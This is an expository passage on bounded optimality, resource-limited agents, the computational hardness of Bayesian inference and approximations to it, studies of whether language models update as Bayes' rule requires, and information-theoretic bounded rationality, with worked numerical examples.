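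The paper's larger example is a simulated machine that reads postcodes and sorts letters, where each letter has to leave before the next one arrives. A real sorter of the time used a single neural network. The simulated machine could use 40 networks, which took from 1 to 40 seconds, with slower ones more accurate, or it could instantly send the letter to a reject bin. At the best speed, about six letters a minute, the optimal sequence performed about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. The advantage grew when letters arrived less regularly. The accuracy curve was an assumption, so the 7% isn't a prediction of what a real sorter would gain.

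Forty networks allow about a trillion sequences in increasing order of quality. The designer can find the best one in roughly a million steps by building long sequences out of the best short ones.

### Nearly as good, on a faster machine

Under strict bounded optimality, a small change in a machine's speed can change which program is best. An agent with a known deadline of 7 seconds should run the slow procedure, but if its processor were 1% slower, the same program would miss the deadline and score nothing. Computer scientists face a similar problem when they compare algorithms, and they usually deal with it by ignoring constant factors in the running time.

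Russell and Subramanian do the same for agents. A program is asymptotically bounded optimal if there is some constant k such that the program, on a machine k times faster, does at least as well as any program does on the original machine. In the worst-case version, the same k must work for every environment above some level of complexity. The definition speeds up the machine instead of giving the program more time because these programs decide when to act, and the environment can change while they compute. A similar definition covers machines with k times more memory.

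This weaker standard allows programs that work whatever the deadline turns out to be. *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (2024) describes a method for building them, from a 1991 paper by Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein. The method runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, then 8, always keeping the latest answer. None of the three procedures can finish within 1 second, so the sequence is the quick procedure, the quick one again, then the slow one.

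On the original machine, this universal program finishes its first quick run at second 2 and its slow run at second 11. With the uniform deadline, it scores 0.16, below the best program's 0.25. On a machine four times faster, the quick answer arrives after half a second and the slow one after 2.75 seconds, and the score rises to 0.55. The best program designed for the faster machine would score 0.58.

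The factor of four comes from the doubling. Runs of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds take 15 seconds in total, and the next run, of 16 seconds, ends at second 31. If the deadline arrives just before then, the agent has only the 8-second answer, while an agent that knew the deadline could have spent almost 31 seconds on one run, which is almost four times as long. In longer schedules, the ratio approaches four but never exceeds it. According to *Interruptible Algorithms for Multiproblem Solving* (2018), Zilberstein and colleagues proved that no other schedule has a better worst case on a single processor. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) adds that, under very mild assumptions, only doubling schedules achieve this worst-case ratio.

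The universal program still needs a rule for when to stop if nothing interrupts it. When each second of delay lowers the value of an answer, the best time to stop depends on the size of that loss, which isn't part of the program. Russell and Subramanian therefore give the program an aspiration level, and it stops at the first answer that reaches that level. This optimal design thus uses Simon's stopping rule, but here the designer has to calculate the level.

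The definition doesn't limit the size of k. A chess program that takes 10⁵⁰ times too long can still count as asymptotically optimal, because it would meet its time limits on a machine 10⁵⁰ times faster. Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with an asymptotically optimal program "unless k were enormous".

### A machine that remembers almost nothing

Memory can limit an agent as much as speed does. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) describes agents that are finite automata. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states, and its current state is its only memory.

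In the task, the world is either good or bad and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching each round. The agent can play safe for a payoff of 0, or take a risk that earns 1 if the world is good and loses 1 if it is bad. It never sees its payoff, but after a risky round it gets one of four signals. Signal 1 appears in 40% of risky rounds when the world is good and 10% when it is bad, and signal 4 has the opposite pattern. The other two signals are less informative. A safe round gives no signal, so an agent that always plays safe never finds out that the world has improved.

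The automaton's states are numbered from 0. In state 0 it takes the safe action, but each round it has some chance of moving to state 1. In every other state it takes the risky action. Signal 1 moves it up a state, signal 4 moves it down, and the other signals have no effect. Its state is a rough tally of recent good news minus bad news.

With two states, a single signal 4 makes the automaton play safe. This happens in 10% of its risky rounds when the world is good and 40% when it is bad. If it goes back to risky play with probability 0.2 per round, it will take the risk in 0.2/(0.2 + 0.1), or two thirds, of good rounds and in 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or one third, of bad ones. The world is good half the time, so the average payoff is about ½ × (2/3 − 1/3), or 0.17. In experiments by Halpern and colleagues, the two-state automaton earned more than 0.15.

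A five-state automaton earned more than 0.4. An oracle that always knew the state of the world would earn 0.5, and an agent that played at random or always did the same thing would earn 0. After several good signals, the five-state automaton can ignore an isolated bad one. Because it rarely stops by mistake in good times, it doesn't need to explore as often in bad times. Leaving aside the delay after each switch, an automaton that explores about 2% of the time takes the risk in 94% of good rounds and only 6% of bad ones.

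Halpern and colleagues prove that automata of this kind approach the oracle's payoff as the number of states grows, provided that the world changes rarely enough. But they couldn't determine the best automaton for each size, so these payoffs are only a lower bound on what the bounded-optimal automaton can achieve with so little memory.

An earlier model by Wilson does have a known optimum. In it, the world never changes, and the agent makes a single decision at an unpredictable moment. The best automaton reacts only to the strongest signal for each possibility, and once it reaches the state at either end, it rarely leaves. The order of the evidence therefore matters a great deal, whereas an agent with unlimited memory could count the signals and ignore their order.

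### When the other player has limits too

The best program is harder to define when the environment contains other agents who are also choosing programs. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. In a single round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

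If they play exactly ten rounds, both will defect in the tenth, since nothing comes after it. Knowing this, neither has a reason to cooperate in the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. They end up with 10 points each, when cooperating throughout would have given them 30 each.

In 1985 the game theorist Abraham Neyman found that limiting the players' memory can remove this problem. As *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains, if both players are automata with at least two states but fewer states than there are rounds, cooperation becomes an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing its program while the other keeps its own.

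Suppose your opponent plays tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies your previous move. If you cooperate throughout, you get 30. You could get 31 by defecting only in the tenth round, when your opponent can no longer respond. But an automaton needs ten states to tell the tenth round from the previous nine, while tit-for-tat needs only two. An automaton with fewer than ten states can't defect in the last round without also defecting earlier, and defecting in the last two rounds gives only 29.

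Deducting points for memory use can have the same effect as capping memory. *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008) shows that it can then be an equilibrium for both players to use tit-for-tat. In the ten-round example, counting the rounds gains a player one point, so it isn't worth doing if the deduction for the extra memory is larger than that. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) points out that if only one player faces the deduction, the other will count the rounds, cooperate until the last and then defect. The player who faces the deduction still does best with tit-for-tat.

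Much larger automata can cooperate too. *Computer Science and Game Theory* summarises Neyman's result for n rounds as roughly that if both automata have between n^(1/k) and n^k states, some equilibrium gives each player an average of more than 3 − 1/k per round. For 1,000 rounds and k = 3, the automata can have between ten and a billion states, and the average is above 2.67. But when both automata have at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ states (512 for ten rounds), the only equilibrium is to defect in every round.

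Russell and Subramanian regard Neyman's theorem as essentially about bounded optimality, with a limit on memory instead of speed. In a later paper, *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, Neyman emphasises that the players still strictly maximise utility. A single agent can't lose from having more memory if the memory is free and the agent runs the best program for its machine, since a larger machine can still run every program that fits on a smaller one. Two players, however, may end up with 10 points each instead of 30 when both get more memory.

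The result may explain little about cooperation outside the mathematics. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* objects that cooperation between automata usually depends on "exhausting" them with a pattern so complicated that following it takes up all their states. Occasional mistaken moves would make this cooperation collapse. The small tit-for-tat example doesn't need a complicated pattern, but it still depends on the players having too few states to count the rounds.

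### Who finds the program?

The computer scientist Sanmay Das defends bounded optimality in *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems* (2006), but stresses how hard the designer's task is. Das writes that the designer now carries the burden of rationality, but "the burden still exists". For any reasonably complex problem, the best program will be incredibly hard to find and may be hard to recognise.

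Even choosing the order of a few procedures can be difficult. Russell and Subramanian report a proof by John Binder that if the designer's algorithm can look up the probability of a deadline at only one point in time per lookup, the number of lookups may grow exponentially. Testing whole programs one by one is infeasible when the number of programs has 20 million digits.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows that a more modest search is much easier. Its negative results rely on programs that can run for an unlimited time. If a searcher tests a limited number of proposed programs and limits how long each may run, the search always ends, and any program it returns scores higher than the current one. This is a much weaker result than finding the best program the machine can run, because the score comes from a pass-or-fail test and the searcher tries only a few programs.

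Defenders of bounded optimality have several replies. Das argues that it is more reasonable to expect one big calculation from a designer than a similar calculation from the agent at every decision. If nobody can find the best program, he recommends the best known one, meaning the one we would choose if we had to hand over our own decisions in that area. Learning can also replace some of the designer's calculation. Russell and Subramanian show that if a learning algorithm finds procedures within ε of the best for their running times, and estimates their quality to within e, the resulting program is very likely to be within ε + 2e of the optimum. Evolution can improve a program without anyone calculating anything. *The Roots of Rationality* lists market selection, cultural evolution and genetic evolution among the processes that affect which behaviours persist. However, selection can only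 work on variants that arise, so it isn't guaranteed to reach the best program.

These replies support using bounded optimality as a goal and as a way to compare programs. But they don't provide a general way to check whether an agent is bounded optimal, so outside very simple cases, any claim that it is remains a hypothesis.

### Best in which environments?

The best program depends on the probabilities the designer assigns to different environments. A program built for a known deadline of 7 seconds earns 0.7 if the designer is right and nothing if the deadline comes at 6.9 seconds. The universal program protects against errors about the deadline but not against others, such as a wrong estimate of how good each procedure is.

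If the range of environments is narrow enough, the best program may not reason at all. Halpern and colleagues discuss an agent that gets $1,000 for saying correctly whether a number is prime, loses $1,000 for a wrong answer and gets $1 for passing. If the agent is only ever asked about one number, the best program just prints the right answer. If it may be asked about any number below 2⁴⁰, a complete list of answers would take up 2⁴⁰ bits, about 137 gigabytes. That list wouldn't fit on a machine with 8 megabytes, so a good program has to calculate or pass. Bounded optimality therefore implies something like reasoning only when the environments are too varied for the machine to store an answer to each.

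Das notes that an agent built for many tasks has to divide its resources among them, so it may be the best overall without being the best at any of them. Someone who tested it on a single task could wrongly conclude that its design was poor.

You could try to avoid the choice by including every environment a computer can simulate. AIXI, an idealised agent described in *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), does this. It gives an environment whose program is ℓ bits long a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so ten extra bits reduce the weight about a thousandfold. But the length of a program depends on the computer it is written for, and AIXI's ideal policy is defined without regard to the computation it requires. Marcus Hutter, who proposed AIXI, also considered limits on the length and running time of its policies and its models of the environment.

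Perfect inference has the same dependence, since it starts from a prior that the theory does not specify. Das proposes testing agents on problems as close as possible to those they will meet in practice. This helps when the designer knows roughly where the agent will work, but much less when the agent will face situations nobody has seen.

### What counts as the machine?

The definition also takes the machine as given, although many agents can change their own limits. People learn skills, write things down and buy computers. Musslick and Masís, in *Pushing the Bounds of Bounded Optimality and Rationality*, express the problem with an equation, in which B stands for an agent's limits, c for the mental operations it carries out and E for its environment:

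B at time t + 1 = L(c at time t, B at time t, E)

L describes how learning changes the limits. The agent's current actions partly determine what it will be able to do later, so the definition cannot use a single B.

Some apparent limits may result from good design. Musslick and Masís give the example of following two conversations at once, which people can't do despite having billions of neurons working in parallel. A brain with a separate language area for each ear might manage it. But sharing one set of neurons between tasks makes learning faster, which may be worth more than the ability to listen to two people. A theorist who treated this limit as part of the machine would be assuming something the theory should explain.

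Their answer is to include changes to the limits in what the agent optimises. This works well in simple cases. Suppose the agent with three procedures has 6 seconds and can use the first second to switch to a processor twice as fast. The slow procedure then takes 3.5 seconds and finishes at 4.5, so the agent gets 0.7 instead of 0.5. "Switch, then run the slow procedure" is one more program for the original machine, and the definition ranks it with the others. The machine the agent starts with stays fixed, and anything it can acquire later belongs to the environment.

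The designer then has to know what the agent could acquire and how the agent would use it. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats this as normal for AI agents, which choose tools, keep to budgets, delegate work and decide when to call a human supervisor, so managing their limits is part of what they compute. Russell and Subramanian recognised a related difficulty with learning in 1995. An agent whose program is too small may never settle on one best design and may have to keep rewriting itself as each version becomes obsolete.

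Finding the best program also requires deciding which parts of a system count as the machine and which as the program. If the machine is only the hardware that a neural network runs on, the trained weights are part of the program, and the best program might be a completely different network. If the weights count as part of the machine, only the instructions and notes that the network works from can be improved. The same system could therefore be far from bounded optimal under one description and close to it under the other.

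## Approximate Bayesian inference

A designer who can't search through every program can instead start from the ideal calculation and look for easier ways to get close to it. Approximate Bayesian inference is any procedure that comes near the exact Bayesian answer with less computation. Nearly all large applications of Bayes' rule use it because the exact calculation soon grows too big.

### Why the exact answer is out of reach

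Bayes' rule divides by P(E), the overall probability of the evidence. To compute P(E) directly, an agent has to add up a term for every possible state of the world. The factory machine had two states, faulty and sound, but a machine with 50 parts, each either working or broken, has 2⁵⁰. In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) give other examples of this growth: six variables allow over 3 million causal structures, and ten objects can be sorted into groups in over 100,000 ways.

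A Bayesian network solves the storage problem with a diagram and a set of tables. The diagram has arrows from each variable to the variables it directly influences. Each variable has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of its direct causes, called its parents. For 50 yes-or-no variables with at most three parents each, 50 tables of at most eight rows replace 2⁵⁰ probabilities.

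Using the network may still take far too long. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in these networks is NP-hard, as Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*. A method that was fast on every network could also quickly solve a large family of difficult search problems, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

The proof by Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* encodes a logic puzzle as a network. Their example has four variables, each with three possible values, and four rules about which pairs of values can go together. The network picks all the values at random, checks each rule, and sets a final variable to "true" if every rule holds. Three of the 81 combinations pass, so the final variable is true with probability 3/81. In a large puzzle,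 even deciding whether this probability is above zero means deciding whether the puzzle has a solution.

### Approximation can be just as hard

Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that approximation with guaranteed accuracy is NP-hard too. This is easy to see when the estimate must be within a constant factor of the right answer, because such an estimate is zero only when the right answer is zero. Computing it would therefore solve the puzzle.

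Allowing an estimate to be off by a fixed distance doesn't necessarily make inference easier, because evidence can magnify tiny differences, such as the one between zero and one in a million. Suppose a puzzle has 20 yes-or-no variables. If it has a solution, a random guess finds one with a probability of at least about one in a million. Suppose also that an alarm goes off whenever the guess is right, and goes off falsely one time in a trillion. Given that the alarm has gone off, the probability that the guess was right is about 0.999999 or higher if the puzzle has a solution, and zero if it doesn't. Any estimate of this probability with an error safely below 0.5 is therefore enough to tell whether the puzzle has a solution.

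An agent that ignores the evidence and always answers 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm, randomised or not, can guarantee even a slightly smaller error in the worst case.

Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, proves a similar result about decisions. Suppose an investor can buy, sell or hold. Buying earns 10 if the firm is sound and 1 if it isn't, selling earns the reverse, and holding earns 6 either way. An investor who always holds gets at least 60% of the best achievable expected payoff, whatever the firm reports. Liu's theorem implies that, unless P = NP, no fast deterministic algorithm can guarantee more than 60% for every report and every way a firm might produce its reports. This is true even if only two reports are possible.

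These are worst-case results, and Liu stresses that many particular problems remain easy. But they mean that approximate inference can still be infeasible. Davis, in *Rational representations of uncertainty*, raises this point against a common defence of Bayesian psychology, that people manage intractable inferences by approximating them.

### What makes a problem feasible

One restriction that does help is a tree-like pattern of influence. In a chain of 50 variables where each depends only on the one before, an agent can work out the second variable's probabilities from the first's, the third's from the second's, and so on, finishing in 49 small steps. Treewidth measures how far a network is from being a tree. Kwisthout and colleagues explain that the standard exact algorithm takes time proportional to the size of the network but exponential in its treewidth. They also prove that no algorithm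 can handle arbitrary networks of large treewidth in polynomial time, assuming a conjecture somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP.

Limiting how many parents each variable has, a rule of thumb engineers often draw from this, isn't enough to keep the algorithm's tables small. In a 30 × 30 grid where each cell depends on its neighbours above and to the left, no cell has more than two parents, but the treewidth is at least 30, and the algorithm requires tables with over a billion entries.

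Another restriction is on the probabilities themselves. According to the abstract of *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* (Dagum and Luby, 1997), the hardness result applies to networks that may contain probabilities arbitrarily close to zero. Dagum and Luby built a sampling algorithm for networks without such extremes. As Huggins describes it, the algorithm needs a limit on the factor by which a variable's probability can change when its parents change. A part whose chance of failing varies between 0.001 and 0.002 meets this condition, even though both numbers are small. The rule checks in the puzzle break it because their probabilities jump between 0 and 1. Many ordinary facts also break it, such as that a lamp with no power never lights.

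Liu's investor can also approximate Bayesian inference by accepting good average performance with high probability instead of a guarantee after every report. The investor simulates the reporting process many times for a sound firm and many times for an unsound one, counts how often each produces the report that actually arrived, and uses those frequencies in Bayes' rule. The number of simulations needed grows in proportion to the number of possible reports, so the method is practical only when there aren't too many.

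Many real problems satisfy none of these conditions, and people still use approximate inference on them. Dechter and Rish (2003) observe that some strategies work well in practice despite the hardness results. An online textbook section, *9.4 Probabilistic Inference*, divides approximate methods into those that give a range certain to contain the answer, those whose error is probably small, and those that produce a best-effort estimate with no guarantee.

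### Sampling

The simplest method is to simulate the world many times, throw away the simulations that don't match the evidence, and count how often the hypothesis is true in the rest. In 10,000 simulated days of the factory machine, the warning light comes on about 585 times, and about 90 of those days involve a fault. That gives the right answer, 15%. With 100 matching simulations, the estimate is typically off by about 3.6 percentage points, and halving the error takes four times as many. The number of variables in the model doesn't affect how many matching simulations are needed for a given accuracy.

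Rejection sampling can discard most of its simulations because it keeps only those that match the evidence. If the evidence consists of 20 independent observations, each with a probability of one half, only about one simulation in a million will match all of them.

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) keeps the evidence fixed and wanders among hypotheses instead. The classic version, the Metropolis algorithm, goes like this:

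1. Start with any hypothesis and propose a random change to it.
2. Compute P(E | H) × P(H) for the new hypothesis and for the current one.
3. If the new value is higher, move. If it is lower, move with a probability equal to the new value divided by the old one.
4. Record the current hypothesis, whether or not it has changed, and repeat.

The agent never needs P(E), the sum that made exact inference impossible, because it cancels out of the ratio in step 3. For the factory machine with the light on, "faulty" has the value 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 and "sound" has 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495. From "faulty", the agent always moves to "sound". From "sound", it moves to "faulty" with probability 0.009/0.0495, or 2/11. In the long run it spends 2/13 of its time at "faulty", or about 15.4%, which equals the exact Bayesian posterior probability.

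Markov chain Monte Carlo is guaranteed to be accurate only in the long run. Successive samples resemble each other, so 1,000 of them may contain only as much information as a few dozen independent ones. If two very different explanations both fit the evidence and everything in between fits badly, the chain can spend its whole run at one of them, and you can't tell from its samples that the other exists. A chain that stops early also stays close to its starting point. Some psychologists have proposed this as an explanation of anchoring, in which an initial number pulls later estimates toward it.

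Sampling has the advantage that, under reasonable assumptions, there are distributions a computer can quickly sample from but whose probabilities it can't quickly compute (Huggins).

### Variational inference

Variational inference turns the problem into a search. The agent picks a family of distributions that are easy to work with and looks for the member closest to the posterior. It can't measure the distance directly, because it doesn't know the posterior. But for any candidate distribution q over hypotheses h, it can compute

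L(q) = Σ q(h) log [ P(h, E) / q(h) ]

Since P(h, E) equals P(h | E) × P(E), this rearranges to

log P(E) = L(q) + KL( q ‖ P(h | E) )

where the last term is the KL divergence of q from the posterior, Σ q(h) log [ q(h) / P(h | E) ]. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. So L(q) is a lower bound on log P(E), and the gap between them is exactly the KL divergence. The agent can't change log P(E), so every improvement in L(q) brings q closer to the posterior by the same amount.

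In the factory machine example, if q assigns probability 0.5 to both "faulty" and "sound", then L(q) is −3.165, using natural logarithms. Log P(E) is −2.839. The gap of 0.326 nats equals the KL divergence of q from the true posterior. Changing the probability q assigns to "faulty" to 15.4% closes the gap.

The family contains the right answer in a problem this small, but it usually doesn't in large problems, and the resulting approximation is often overconfident. The simplest family treats all the variables as independent. Suppose the evidence shows that two facts are either both true or both false, with equal probability. An independent q that gives each fact a probability of one half also gives weight to the two impossible combinations, which makes the KL divergence infinite. The best independent q puts all its probability on both facts being true, or all of it on both being false, so the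 agent ends up certain of one explanation even though the other is equally good.

### Learned inference

Sampling and variational inference start over with each problem. The alternative is to train a neural network that takes the evidence as input and outputs the answer in one pass. The designer simulates many pairs of hidden facts and evidence, then trains the network to predict the facts from the evidence. The penalty is minus the log of the probability the network gave to the true facts. On the 585 simulated days with the light on, the total penalty is lowest when the network outputs 90/585. A large enough network with enough training data will therefore approach the Bayesian posterior, even though nobody computed the posterior to train it. Liu lists several systems of this kind, including neural networks and a random forest trained on simulated data.

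Like the stored rules for when to stop thinking, a trained network is worthwhile only if it is used on many questions, and it may be badly wrong on unfamiliar ones. It also cannot work longer on a hard case. The hardness results still apply, so a network of reasonable size can be accurate only on problems with enough structure for it to exploit.

### From guessing to perfect inference

Varying the number of samples an agent draws can take it from trivial behaviour to perfect inference. Suppose an agent must choose between two options, and the evidence makes the first one better with probability 0.7. An agent with perfect inference picks the first option and is right 70% of the time. More thinking can't improve on that, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the evidence.

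The sampling agent in Vul and colleagues' analysis draws k possible worlds from its posterior and chooses the option that most of them favour. If the first option is correct with probability 0.7 and the majority favours it with probability q, the agent's accuracy is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q). The last column of the table accounts for time, assuming that acting takes ten seconds and each sample takes one second.

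| Samples (k) | Chance of picking the better bet | Expected accuracy | Correct decisions per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 180 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 190 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 170 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 152 |
| 21 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 80 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0 |

The first sample provides 40% of the possible improvement. A second adds nothing, because an agent whose two samples disagree has to choose between them at random. An agent that waits for the exact answer never acts, and the agent that takes one sample makes the most correct decisions per hour.

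The agent doesn't know in advance that the probability is 0.7, so Vul and colleagues average over all possible values, treating them as equally likely. Average accuracy is then 1/2 with no samples, 2/3 with one, 7/10 with three, and 3/4 in the limit. If acting takes R times as long as drawing a sample, the rate of correct decisions is proportional to

accuracy / (R + k)

One sample beats none when (2/3)/(R + 1) is greater than (1/2)/R, which requires R to be above 3. The paper puts this threshold at 2, but its assumptions give 3. Three samples beat one only when R is above 39. If a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, one sample is best until R reaches 9. More sophisticated stopping rules hardly change these results. An agent that can stop as soon as its samples clearly favour one side should still draw no more than about one sample on average when R is below 25 and mistakes carry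 no penalty.

Statisticians routinely draw hundreds or thousands of samples, and Jacob Bernoulli thought that "moral certainty" about a probability required over 25,000. They use so many because they want to know the probability itself, while someone making a choice only needs to know whether it is above or below one half.

Vul and colleagues use this calculation to explain an odd pattern in human judgment. When people guess the total baking time of a cake that has already been in the oven for 45 minutes, the median guess is close to the Bayesian optimum, but individual guesses are distributed much like the posterior, as if each person had drawn one or a few samples from it. Critics had argued that an account in which people use two samples is not Bayesian at all. The calculation partly answers this objection by showing how an agent that aims at Bayesian decisions could end up using so few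 samples.

The result depends on generous assumptions, however. The samples have to come from the correct posterior, and with MCMC a single good sample may take thousands of steps. Another decision also has to be waiting, so that saving time is useful. A patient choosing whether to have an operation gains little by choosing quickly. Finally, the payoffs have to be symmetrical or nearly so, with no rare disaster that a few samples would miss.

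### Close beliefs and good decisions

An approximate reasoner's beliefs can be close to the exact posterior and still lead to a costly decision, so closeness alone is not a reliable way to grade it. Suppose the exact probability of a €1,000,000 accident is 0.001, and a precaution that prevents it costs €500. The expected loss without the precaution is €1,000, so the agent should pay for it. An agent that puts the probability at 0.0001 expects to lose only €100 and doesn't pay, which leaves it €500 worse off on average. Its belief is wrong by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and the KL divergence from the exact distribution to the agent's is about 0.0014 nats.

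Now suppose an agent must choose which of two boxes to open. Only one contains a prize, which is worth the same in either box. The exact probabilities that the prize is in the left and right boxes are 0.55 and 0.45, but the agent believes they are 0.95 and 0.05. The KL divergence is about 0.69 nats, nearly 500 times larger than in the previous example, but the error does not reduce the agent's expected reward because it opens the left box either way.

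If an agent's estimate of an accident's probability is off by ε, its estimate of the expected loss is off by ε times the size of the loss. A close approximation therefore keeps the error small when the stakes are modest, but this guarantee is nearly useless when the stakes are enormous, because even a small ε can produce a large error.

An agent can sometimes make a better estimate by deliberately sampling from the wrong distribution. If it draws 100 samples from the correct one, it will usually see no examples of a rare accident. If it oversamples accidents by a factor of 100, it will see about nine, and it can correct for this by giving each one a hundredth of the weight of an ordinary sample. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* proposes that people's tendency to think too much about extreme events may be a rational use of limited time for a similar reason.

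Davis goes further and points to cases in which non-Bayesian heuristics outperform approximate Bayesian inference with the same resources. *Satisficing Mentalizing* (Pöppel and Kopp, 2019) reports a related result. People steered through mazes with different amounts of information, and the study tried to predict their moves. One program considered every combination of beliefs and goals a person might have. Another used a simple model until its predictions started to fail, then switched to a different one. The switching program used less computation and predicted the moves better. Both programs did exact inference, so the first program did worse because of its assumptions about people rather than approximation error, and more inference would not have corrected those assumptions.

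### Do language models update as Bayes' rule requires?

Large language models are a natural place to look for learned inference because they are trained to predict what comes next. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) tests how they update using a Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, which measures the correlation between two quantities. The first is the log likelihood ratio, which is how strongly a piece of evidence favours one hypothesis over another according to the model's own probabilities. The second is the change in the model's log odds after it has seen the evidence. Bayes' rule requires the two to be equal, but they can be perfectly correlated without being equal, so a model that always shifted its log odds half as far as it should would still score a perfect 1.

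Models can fail even this lenient test over longer interactions. In the strategic games studied in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), the coefficient fell as play went on. For beliefs decoded from inside the models, it had fallen below half its initial value by round 10 of the simpler games.

The order of the evidence shouldn't affect the posterior, because multiplying the same likelihoods in a different order gives the same result. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) tested this with decisions about whether to convict a defendant. The judgments of large models correlated moderately with exact posteriors, but the probability of conviction dropped sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence. Order effects persisted even with a prompt to use Bayesian updating.

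Some results are weaker evidence of Bayesian reasoning than they appear to be. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) found that GPT-4o and Claude reported posteriors close to the ones implied by their own priors and likelihoods. But it also reports that 99.0% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 95.6% of Claude's were infinite, meaning the models treated the evidence as conclusive. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior of 1 for almost any prior, so a model can match it without weighing its prior against the evidence.

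The most favourable evidence, also among the most recent, comes from *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026). The study first checked whether models' probabilities were coherent. If a model gives 0.6 to one outcome and 0.5 to the only alternative, betting at those probabilities means paying 1.10 for a pair of bets that returns exactly 1. The study then used a game of Twenty Questions and a world of fictional proteins, in which the experimenters set the prior and the rules linking each protein to its test results, so that the models' answers could be compared with a correct posterior. Models that answered without reasoning generally violated Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models computed the correct posteriors exactly and stayed consistent over more than ten pieces of evidence. When they could run code, they also came close on versions with no exact formula, which require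 something like simulation.

The same kind of system can therefore update its beliefs poorly when it answers immediately and well when it does the Bayesian calculation explicitly. However, the protein world tests only the calculation. A scientist or a juror also has to estimate how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis, and a model that gets those likelihoods wrong will reach the wrong answer even if it applies Bayes' rule correctly.

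Training can improve the quick answers too. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, studied small models that, in each of five rounds, recommend one of three flights and then see which one the user preferred. One model was trained on the recommendations of an exact Bayesian program and another on the users' true choices. The first matched the Bayesian recommendation 84% of the time and the second 69%, while the model they both started from was near chance. The comparison somewhat favours the first model, since it was trained to imitate the recommendations it is scored against. With unlimited data, true choices should also teach a model how likely each flight is to be the one the user wants. The Bayesian program's recommendations are probably a less noisy training signal, because they don't depend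 on preferences that the evidence has yet to reveal.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also decoded the models' beliefs about each user's preferences from their internal activity. Models with more accurate decoded beliefs made better recommendations overall. Across individual cases, however, the error in the decoded beliefs didn't predict how far the model's choice probabilities were from the Bayesian ones. This may be partly because the decoding is imperfect, but you would also expect it if many different beliefs about a user lead to the same flight recommendation.

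## Treating limits as a price on information

Deadlines, small memories and slow procedures limit an agent in different ways. Information-theoretic bounded rationality ignores these differences and models all such limits as a single penalty for departing from a default. The default is a distribution over actions that describes what the agent would do without thinking about the decision at hand. Thinking shifts probability towards better actions, and the penalty grows as the agent moves further from its default. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) brings together about a decade of work on this idea.

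### The objective and its solution

Write p₀(x) for the default probability of action x, p(x) for its probability after the agent has thought, and U(x) for its utility. The agent chooses p to maximise

F(p) = Σ p(x) U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) log [ p(x) / p₀(x) ]

The first sum is expected utility. The second is the KL divergence of p from the default, and 1/β is the price per unit of divergence. Physicists use the same expression for the free energy of a gas, where β corresponds to inverse temperature.

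To find the best p, define a candidate distribution:

p*(x) = p₀(x) exp(βU(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ p₀(x) exp(βU(x))

Taking logarithms gives U(x) = (1/β) ( log [ p*(x) / p₀(x) ] + log Z ). Putting this into the objective and cancelling terms leaves

F(p) = (1/β) log Z − (1/β) KL( p ‖ p* )

As in variational inference, only the KL divergence depends on p, so F is highest when p equals p*. The agent therefore does best by multiplying each action's default probability by exp(β × utility) and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

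Suppose three actions have utilities 0, 1 and 2, and the default is to pick one at random. The last column of the table applies to a search procedure explained below.

| β | Probabilities of the three actions | Expected utility | Information (bits) | Average draws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.19, 0.31, 0.51 | 1.32 | 0.11 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 | 1.58 | 0.38 | 2.0 |
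| 2 | 0.02, 0.12, 0.87 | 1.85 | 0.95 | 2.6 |
| Infinite | 0, 0, 1 | 2.00 | 1.58 | 3.0 |

At β = 1, the agent gets 58% of the possible improvement with 24% of the information that perfect choice requires. An agent that took the best action 58% of the time and otherwise chose at random would also average 1.58, but it would need 0.44 bits instead of 0.38. It would make the worst mistake as often as the milder one, whereas under the β formula with a uniform default, worse mistakes are always rarer. The β formula is about the simplest one that has this property and ranges from trivial behaviour to perfect choice.

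A negative β describes an agent that favours worse actions, like the factory operator who stops the machine only when the warning light is off.

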